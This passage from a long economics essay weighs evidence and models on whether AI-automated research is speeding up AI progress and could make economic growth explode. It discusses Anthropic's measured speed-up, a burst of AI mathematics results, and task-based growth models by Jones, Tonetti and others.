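That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's measure of autonomous work. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast for a tenfold speed-up overall. That could be true, since people now do much of this work with AI's help, and AI's autonomous share may have grown between August and October. But AI would then be speeding up the work much more by assisting people than by working autonomously, and the main evidence for assistance on that scale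 is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a more modest explanation, attributing less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for increases in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to buy more of this computing power when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if computing for experiments rises in step with labour.

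Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand the computing it uses for experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. His explanation also seems more plausible than a tenfold speed-up, since it requires AI to have contributed much less. If he is right, some of the past year's acceleration came from buying more hardware, so the year is a poor guide to how fast progress would be with fixed hardware.

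### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians need no laboratories, factories or training runs, so their field comes close to showing what happens when research effort alone increases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Annualized, the recent rate is 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the earlier average. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of these problems.

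Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI did not get its results merely by searching for counterexamples. The share was similar in the largest batch, which OpenAI released in October. Its model produced solutions or partial results for 372 of about 4,000 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per result was still only about $1,000 to $11,000.

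In the idea production function, research effort has to rise at least sixtyfold to make progress sixty times as fast, unless λ is above one. The mathematics results therefore show that AI can increase useful research effort by a very large factor within months. They also show that slow progress doesn't always mean there are few ideas left to find, because human mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades.

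They are much weaker evidence about β. Mathematicians had built up the list over generations, and only 68 of the 100 problems remain. At the recent rate, the remaining problems would run out in just over a year, so the count of solved problems has to slow down soon even if progress in mathematics does not. A better measure would be how many newly posed problems each generation of AI can solve for the same money. The list also leaves out one part of research, choosing the questions, because people did that.

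The burst in mathematics also isn't evidence of a self-improvement loop, because the field gained a powerful new tool from outside, and a theorem about prime numbers does little to improve the next AI model. Progress in mathematics sped up far more than progress at Anthropic, though the two measures are so different that the ratio means little. The most likely reason for the larger speedup is that a mathematician can check a proof without training a model, whereas an AI researcher often has to wait for an experiment.

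### Why productivity statistics show nothing yet

The preliminary figure of 0.8% for American TFP growth in 2025 is almost no evidence about the effect of automated research, because most of the automation came later. AI still completed only 1% of Anthropic's research work autonomously in March 2026, and OpenAI's agents did not exceed its staff in working time until June. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's neutral ratings for productivity date from July, and the official annual TFP figure for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

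Even then, the effect could be hard to see. If one worker in ten uses AI to save a tenth of their working time, that saves 1% of all labour and raises TFP by about 0.7%, assuming labour earns two thirds of income. Spread over two years, this would add a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which an economist could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so making them ten times faster would barely show in economic data until other businesses used the results. Output may lag further where it depends on work that AI cannot do.

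### What the three conceptions predicted

Extending a smooth curve worked well for public models. Their time horizons kept doubling roughly every three and a half months, so a forecaster who expected a return to seven months would have been badly wrong. But the jump in mathematics and the change at Anthropic fit the strong claim of accelerating change less well. Kurzweil expected the pace of technical progress to double each decade, whereas Anthropic's appears to have doubled in about a year.

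Forecasts of the speed-up were poor but not worthless. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Greenblatt correctly expected a speed-up, and METR has not ruled out a factor of 1.3. The strong event-horizon claim requires more unpredictability than this, but it remains untested because AI that surpasses people at everything has not arrived.

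The core claim of the intelligence explosion has held up best so far. AI is helping with AI research, and progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up partly as a result. The strong claim requires this acceleration to cause further acceleration.

### Telling a burst from a loop

A tool that arrives once and never improves can double the pace of research, but diminishing returns then wear the gain away. Suppose that software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, with staff and computing growing just fast enough to sustain that. If a new tool doubles the pace, the pace relative to normal after t years is

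1 ÷ (1 − ½ × 3^(−βt))

The table uses two values of β from research on AI software. The first is close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and the second is Davidson and Houlden's central assumption.

| Time since the tool arrived | Pace if β is 1 | Pace if β is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0 times normal | 2.0 times normal |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.4 |

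If Anthropic's pace falls back in this way over the next year or two, the speed-up was probably a burst. If it stays doubled or keeps rising, research effort must be growing faster than before. The cause could be better AI, more computing power, or the spread of existing AI to tasks that researchers had still been doing themselves. A company can automate each task only once, so acceleration from this last source eventually ends.

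Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on the compounding, which METR's main estimate cannot establish because it compares growth rates in only two periods, and the next rate may not be higher. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

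Tadepalli's condition for a self-sustaining loop assumes fixed staff and hardware. No leading company holds either fixed, so researchers have to subtract the effect of hiring and new hardware. To do that, they need to know how much computing power goes to experiments, to running AI researchers and to training new models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how the company allocates its computing power and of the share of research that AI performs. If several companies published both regularly, outsiders could check whether software gains were accelerating after accounting for the extra hardware and staff, and whether they kept accelerating once AI's share of the work had levelled off.

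## How automated research could make the whole economy's growth explode

Faster AI research affects the rest of the economy only when its results are used for work outside the AI companies. The simplest argument for explosive growth therefore starts with production, without a theory of research. It assumes that machines can do every job, including building more machines.

### When output can build workers

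Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe such an economy with the equation

output = A K + B L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Suppose A is 1, people reinvest 40% of output, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year, and output soon grows at nearly the same rate. This growth requires no new inventions. In today's economy, there are eventually too few people to work with extra machines, but here machines can do the workers' jobs, so building more machines also adds labour.

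If A also improves steadily, the growth rate keeps rising, as it does in Nordhaus's model. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages could rise or fall. People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about saving this cannot stop the acceleration, because the return on investment keeps rising too.

Even an expensive machine that could do all human work would eventually be worth buying if its cost stayed fixed while wages rose. If it cost 20 times as much as the workers it replaced, and wages grew by 2% a year, it would break even after about 150 years. This makes explosive growth plausible at some point, but gives no reason to expect it soon. Explosive growth this century would require AI and robots to become much cheaper, which research could make happen.

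### Why automating research alone may not be enough

If AI takes over research while people remain essential for producing everything else, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more AI researchers. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to technology. As in the software loop, growth accelerates only if r exceeds one. For the whole economy r is about one third, so with a constant population, technology would still improve more and more slowly. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year.

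A large burst could still happen along the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain is thought to. The chips' total capacity had been doubling every ten months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how large the burst might be. In its model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade takes about a 600-fold increase in research effort. In its conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Technology would become about 50 times as productive over that decade, growing 48% a year, before allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

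These results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about spending on AI researchers. In Trammell and Korinek's long-run model, that spending grows only as fast as output. The scenario instead extends recent trends in chips and software. Spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2% of American GDP in 2024, so it could outgrow the economy for years, but its share cannot rise more than about fiftyfold. Even a temporary acceleration in research might produce the robots needed to automate everything else, which would lead to lasting acceleration in the economy.

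AI might also raise r. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange information slowly, whereas a company could build one larger AI system instead of many small ones. It could also copy its best researcher, so average ability need not fall as research expands. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that r would be about 0.6 without that decline, which is almost double the usual figure but still below one.

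Some theories imply that automated research would do much less. A company that invents a better product profits from it until a rival invents a better one. If inventions arrived ever faster, those profits would end sooner, and companies would have less reason to pay for research. In one model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, partly automating research lowers growth. This is a serious objection to models in which more research capacity automatically means more research. The objection is weaker where governments pay for the research, or where companies can profit from an invention very quickly.

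### Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers

Automating production and research together produces a much stronger loop than automating research alone. The first driver that Erdil and Besiroglu identify is this combination. Let d measure the returns to building more machines and AI workers once they can replace people, so that doubling them multiplies output by 2^d. If exact copies of every factory and worker produce exactly twice as much, d is one. Growth accelerates if

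r + d > 1

If r is 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68. Doubling all machines and AI workers would then need to raise output by just 60%, because the larger economy would also pay for more research.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models depend on a knife-edge condition, because if d is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually stop growth that comes from accumulating machines. That is true without technological progress, but research allows d to fall below one by a fairly wide margin. The essay's better objection is that r may not stay at 0.32. It argues that the returns to research will trend towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, which would push the required value of d back towards one.

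Erdil and Besiroglu's second driver does not require technology to improve. They argue that investment alone could produce growth of 30% a year if AI workers were cheap enough. If $1 of hardware performs 2 × 10^18 calculations a year, an AI worker that matches the brain's estimated 10^15 calculations a second costs about $15,000. At that cost, the economy reaches 30% growth if it invests 20% of its output, a normal rate for rich countries.

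The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. Growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate and to that cost raised to the power of −0.7. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, which is within the range of expert estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only about 6%. Adding a $100,000 industrial robot to each $15,000 AI worker would have a similar effect. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, so the cost of a $150,000 AI worker would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years, excluding any robot.

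The third driver is a one-off gain from automating many tasks quickly. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks almost without limit, people move to the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Output would then rise a hundredfold. If that happened within 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year and then stop. But the calculation assumes practically unlimited AI labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu thought all the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

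They consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy, and regard probabilities below 20% as unreasonably low. They reviewed nine objections and judged that five were unlikely to prevent explosive growth and four were very unlikely to do so. They still put the odds at only about even because at least one of the nine might prevent it, and because growth models may be unreliable so far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

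Davidson reached a more cautious conclusion in 2021, calling explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the probability at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. Besides the growth models, he relied on what he called an ignorance perspective: growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another acceleration. He also thought stagnation was plausible because population growth is slowing.

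In the most thorough survey Davidson found of economists' growth forecasts to 2100, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. But the survey did not mention advanced AI or include questions about extreme outcomes, and the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten. It is better evidence of what economists expect without AI than of how AI would affect growth.

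### How the loops combine

Davidson and colleagues address what happens when AI does only part of the work in production and research, which none of these calculations covers. They treat the economy as a network in which progress in one area helps the others. They call growth explosive when it is superexponential, whether or not it reaches 30% a year.

The quantity that ties the network together is AI labour, the total amount of work that AI systems can do. It depends on the efficiency of the software, the quality of the chips and the number of chips that people can afford. Suppose that AI labour rises by 1% for some outside reason, such as a gift of extra chips. The effects then spread as follows:

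- **Software.** If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort rises by f_S per cent. Diminishing returns, β_S, limit the eventual improvement in software to f_S/β_S per cent.
- **Hardware.** In the same way, better chip research improves chips by f_H/β_H per cent.
- **General technology.** Research in the rest of the economy raises total factor productivity by f_A/β_A per cent. Higher productivity also pays for more machines, which raise output further. If capital earns a share α of income, the total gain in output is f_A/((1−α)β_A) per cent.
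- **Production.** If AI does a share f_Y of the work in producing goods and services, output rises by f_Y per cent once investment in other machines has caught up.

The first two effects make each chip do more work, and the last two pay for more chips. Together they determine how much further AI labour the original 1% creates. Growth accelerates if the answer is more than 1%:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

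As in a nuclear chain reaction, only the total matters, so an area can contribute even when it could not sustain the loop alone.

The table illustrates the condition using a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research, and a labour share (1−α) of 0.6. Each weight is how much an area would contribute if AI did all the work in that area. The last column uses the shares from a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else.

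| Area | Weight | Contribution with 13.3% automated everywhere | Contribution with the simulation's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Total | 7.54 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Automating slightly more than 13% of the work in every area would be enough for growth to accelerate. So would automating just over 20% of hardware research and nothing else. Automating all software research would only reach the threshold for acceleration, and automating all general research would fall well short of it.

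Hardware matters so much because its returns have diminished so slowly. This fits Forethought's judgement that loops involving better chips are more likely to sustain acceleration than software alone. But it also makes the 13% figure depend heavily on the estimate of β for chip research. If chip research had benefited from other fields enough to make its true β 0.29, the required share would be about 17%. If its β were as high as the rest of the economy's, the share would be 35%.

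These low thresholds are consistent with the fact that computers already do much of the routine work of designing chips and growth has not exploded. The measured β for chips already includes the help that designers got from better computers, so f_H should count only automation beyond that. This makes it hard to tell how close any industry is to the threshold. Anthropic's AI autonomously completed 26% of the company's own research in August, but that figure cannot be entered directly into the formula because the company's research tasks are not the same as the world's.

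### A singularity in six years

In the simulation, which Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years. The table gives some idea why. Software automation brings the loop to the threshold, and a little automation elsewhere takes it past. The date rests on several assumptions:

- Tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. The formula implies an elasticity of one, so 1% more AI labour always helps by the same percentage, however much AI labour there already is.
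- AI does all software research from the start, so the six years do not include the time needed to get there.
- The returns to research stay the same as technology advances.
- Higher output pays for more chips, and factories can supply them.
- Each improvement immediately speeds up the next. With any minimum generation time, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity.

The first assumption matters most. If AI labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, software's weight could be much lower than one. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed computing power gives a weight of 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.5, the total in the last column drops from 1.33 to 0.83, and growth no longer accelerates. Raising automation in the other areas from 5% to 8% would make growth accelerate again, so the network is less fragile than the software loop alone. With an elasticity below one, however, the weights would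 shrink as AI labour became abundant, and no fixed share of automation short of 100% could keep growth accelerating forever.

### Outrunning the bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Trammell and Korinek's model of complementary tasks helps explain why: each task that AI takes over lets people concentrate on the rest, which raises the limit on output.

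With an elasticity of one half, the limit is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks that still need people. If that share falls by 10% a year, for example from 50% of tasks to 45% in the first year, the limit rises by 23% a year. Explosive growth at a steady 30% requires the share to fall by about 12% a year, so that it halves about every five years. For growth to keep accelerating, the share has to fall by a larger percentage each year.

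That is less demanding than it sounds, because automating one percentage point of all tasks each year removes a growing fraction of the tasks that remain. At this elasticity, the limit rises by 23% when the share of tasks not yet automated falls from 10% to 9%, and by 56% when it falls from 5% to 4%. But the last tasks must be no harder to automate than earlier ones, and investment must supply enough machines.

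*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one reason why automation might speed up by itself. In its model, AI learns to do tasks from data, which accumulate faster when more people work on each task. Automation moves workers onto the remaining tasks, so AI learns those faster. If people also reinvest part of their output, the model reaches full automation and infinite output at the same finite date.

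The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI can eventually automate every task given more data. Some tasks may remain with people because they produce little useful data or because customers want a person to do them. If the set of these weak links stops shrinking, even when it is small, the limit stops rising too.

### Physical limits

Explosive growth could begin while the economy is still far from physical limits, though growth cannot continue forever on a finite planet. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could increase its energy use about a thousandfold before using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Built-up land covers 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the economy grew by 30% a year and needed as much land and energy per unit of output as it does now, it would run out of land to build on after about 16 years and sunlight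 after about 26.

Physical limits are therefore a good argument against infinite output but a poor one against a decade of explosive growth. However, particular materials could run short before growth reaches those limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that solar panels covering an area equal to 2% of the oceans, enough to raise energy use a hundredfold, would need 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and estimated undiscovered deposits total less than 7 billion tonnes. The Earth's crust contains far more, but at concentrations too low to mine profitably today, so builders would need better mining technology or a substitute for copper.

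Limits can also slow growth long before they stop it. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource, "land", and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between it and everything else. Once machines can replace workers, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. At 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, so American TFP growth of 0.9% a year would support economic growth of 18% a year. That would be an enormous change, but the rate would stay constant and fall short of explosive growth.

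But with automated research, growth can accelerate despite the fixed supply of land. If land earns 5% of income, d is 0.95, and adding an r of 0.32 brings the total to 1.27, which is above the threshold of one. Growth would not accelerate this way if land or energy were a strict complement to machines, because its share of income would rise towards 100% as it became scarce. Natural resources' share has not risen much so far, which suggests that no such shortage is close.

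Erdil and Besiroglu also considered limits that nobody has thought of. Population growth was the bottleneck that ended the last great acceleration, after economic growth had sped up roughly thirtyfold. Treating such bottlenecks as random events gives about a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure because they examined the most likely candidates and found none severe enough to prevent that acceleration. One example is little to base a probability on, but checking the candidates they could identify also gives little reassurance about unknown ones.

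### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or use copyright law to keep data away from AI developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold almost everywhere for decades. The potential gains would tempt every government to relax them, and better software would make powerful AI cheaper to train in secret. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed but not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

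Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Workers, machines and blueprints were smuggled out of the country anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

The example shows that a ban is hard to enforce, but regulation could prevent explosive growth just by slowing automation. If automation raises output a hundredfold, growth averages 36% a year when the increase takes 15 years, but only 8% when it takes 60. Licensing rules and liability law could cause much of that delay without any international agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that explosive growth would require only one country to waive its permitting rules and grow as fast as possible, because that country would soon have most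 of the world's industry. That argument is strong if the country can make or buy everything it needs, including advanced chips, but weaker if it depends on suppliers in countries that regulate.

### Slow investment

An automated economy would still need time to build factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the usual time to build a power station or high-tech factory at one to three years, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Suppose automated factories could build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three quarters of them did so while the rest made other goods. The number of factories would then grow by 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. If only a fifth built new factories, close to the share of output that rich countries usually invest, the number would grow by less than 10% a year.

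Robots might pay for themselves faster. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock could do the work of five people earning $50,000 a year each. After running costs of $25,000 a year, it would earn back its price in under six months. The first robots might well be that profitable, but as more were built, competition among them would lower the price of their work.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a delay of a few years between investing money and getting a working AI labour force reduces growth only slightly. They also point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so the threshold is only twice the fastest growth on record for a large economy. But China was installing technology that already existed elsewhere, and economies at the frontier have never grown nearly as fast.

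The foundation's essay also argues that if the owners of capital reinvested all their income, factories would make more than anyone wanted to buy, and profits would collapse. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, however, people invest only a fifth of output and consume the rest. Growth would then require people to keep finding things they wanted to buy as their incomes doubled every two or three years.

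Investment delays matter most for forecasts about the near future. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists predictions from people in the AI industry that range from 10% to 100% annual growth. Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to explode, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because AI will affect GDP "with long and variable lags". They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

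Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, get GDP growth of 15% a year by 2030 only in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the model that reaches a singularity in six years, so the difference comes from how much work AI takes over and how easily the rest of the economy keeps up, not from rival schools of economics. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so someone could accept both their forecast and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds for the century.

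## How hard-to-automate tasks limit growth

Economists who expect slow change may still think AI is a powerful technology. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well raise growth rates. He expects the large gains to come late, because some essential work will still need people. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, and it can invert a matrix almost instantly. Its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

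Jones calls such steps weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

### An economy made of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) turns this idea into a growth model. Output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. People do each task until it is automated.

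Automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. Each newly automated task raises it. But as machines multiply, the things they make become cheap and spending on them falls, which lowers capital's share. This is Baumol's cost disease again, with human work as the sector where productivity grows slowly.

The two effects can balance. Suppose machines do half of all tasks today and take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. After a century they do 93%. If the elasticity is 0.3, output per worker grows at about 2.9% a year in the long run, and growth does not speed up as automation nears completion. In a similar simulation by Aghion and his co-authors, workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks.

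The model therefore offers a possible reason why American growth has been so steady through 150 years of automation. But it assumes, without explaining why, that machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If that fraction rises, growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues admit that they assume the speed of automation because economists don't know enough to model it.

### What free software would be worth

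Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same kind of model to ask what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of one half, and with S for software and N for everything else, output is

output = 1 ÷ (0.02/S + 0.98/N)

If S and N both start at 1, so does output. Unlimited software removes the first term and raises output to 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, a one-time gain of about 2%. For any elasticity σ below one, unlimited supply of something with a starting share s of GDP multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

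| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from free software (2% of GDP) | Gain from free cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The last column assumes that cognitive workers earn a third of GDP, which is half of labour's share. Jones and Tonetti conclude that, at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work at no cost would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

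That figure understates the eventual gain because the formula holds everything else constant. The people who used to do cognitive work would presumably take other jobs. If they are half the workforce and become as productive in those jobs as the people already there, output rises by 48% rather than 19%, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. The richer economy would also invest more, and once its capital stock had returned to the usual ratio to output, the total gain would be about 170%. Spread over 30 years, that adds a little over three percentage points to annual growth. This is enormous by historical standards, but it is temporary and far below 30% a year. For software alone, these adjustments matter much less.

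### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future include these adjustments and rest on an account of the past. When a machine becomes just cheap enough to replace a worker, switching saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a person's doubles within twenty years of the switch.

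This leads to a simple formula for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average. Multiplying 0.35 by 3.6 gives almost 1.3 points, so machines' faster improvement accounts for all the TFP growth. The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of TFP growth, is about −0.1% a year.

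The paper then considers what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%. Better machines would have benefited very little of the economy, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. In retail and software, freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of later growth.

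These results depend on how quickly automation spread, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how automated they were in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error.

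If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the paper's minimum estimate of machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that freezing automation would have reduced growth much. Changing the elasticity to 0.1 lowers the 87% figure to 57%, while changing it to 0.5 raises the figure to 134%, meaning that TFP would have fallen. Spreading machines to new tasks plausibly mattered a great deal, but the 87% figure depends heavily on these assumptions.

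### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that research improves both machines and people, and that output funds research. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They set λ to one and β to three, so r is one third, close to the economy-wide estimate. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

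In the March 2026 draft, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI follows past patterns. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This second simulation starts with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so 2060 is better read as about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving at the computer industry's pace.

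The numbers have changed with each version. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) quotes the abstract of an early draft, and Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk give newer results than the March draft.

| | Early 2026 draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: extra income by 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past patterns: extra income by 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
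| Computer industry everywhere: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computer industry everywhere: income in 2050, relative to the old trend | – | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The slow scenario has hardly changed, but the fast one has become faster. In the slow scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. Later, growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if some tasks still need people, it falls towards the rate at which people improve.

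Whether growth explodes in the intermediate case, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti call this strength Φ and give an approximate formula:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) ÷ g

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines initially take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of output (3%, including population growth). Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is just under one based on past patterns and about two based on the computer industry.

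The slow future is therefore very close to the threshold of one, with a more exact Φ of 0.95. Because Φ is proportional to r, raising r from 0.33 to 0.36 would push it above one. An elasticity of 0.5 would also do so, giving a Φ of 1.3. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year if the population kept growing by 1%, though the same formula gives no long-run growth with a constant population. Crossing the threshold would not by itself bring an early explosion, because acceleration takes many generations when Φ is near one, and the explosion takes decades even when Φ is two.

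### The critics' case, and replies

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, which a growth economist could have recognised ten years ago. The model assumes that each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back, because that research pays best. That is true, but companies have had the same incentive since 1950, so the measured pace of automation already includes their response. The objection works only if AI lets companies overcome bottlenecks more easily than earlier technologies did.

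The same essay suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, to Jones and Tonetti's model. But the model's machines can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough at, and investment already adds more of them. The time machines take to become good at the remaining tasks slows growth in the model, so adding digital workers would change nothing unless it also shortened that time.

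The essay's criticism of the research equation is more serious. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, which would raise r. Ekerdt and Wu estimate an r of 0.6 for research without a decline in average ability. With that value, the slow future's Φ would be about 1.7. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds itself up while the rest of science does not.

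Weak links still limit how much such a loop could raise GDP. Until machines could also do physical work, automating cognitive work would give only the one-off gains calculated above, however clever AI became. The calculation leaves out the important possibility that very capable AI would quickly design good robots.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects good robots soon, arguing that robot software can already learn about as well as people can and that the remaining needs are mostly more computing power, more training data and fairly routine hardware engineering. The blogger predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation for that year. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about AI systems that can learn many kinds of task.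 The blogger adds that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

The last point holds for labour. Most estimates of substitution between capital and labour come from periods when machines could do only some tasks. If machines could do every task, they could replace workers completely, even if the tasks remained as hard to substitute for one another as before. The old estimates don't show when that will happen. But the elasticity between tasks would still matter for anything else in short supply, such as energy, and the blogger expects such limits after 2030.

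The forecast for robots is less well supported. It relies partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend to physical work, though the trend covers mostly software tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep rewiring old buildings and calming dementia patients at night for at least several decades. Jones also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA race. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because the job involves much more than reading scans. Both examples involve narrower systems than the blogger has in mind. They are good evidence that people can remain essential after most of a job is automated, but weaker evidence about how long automating the rest will take.

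### Estimates for the next ten years

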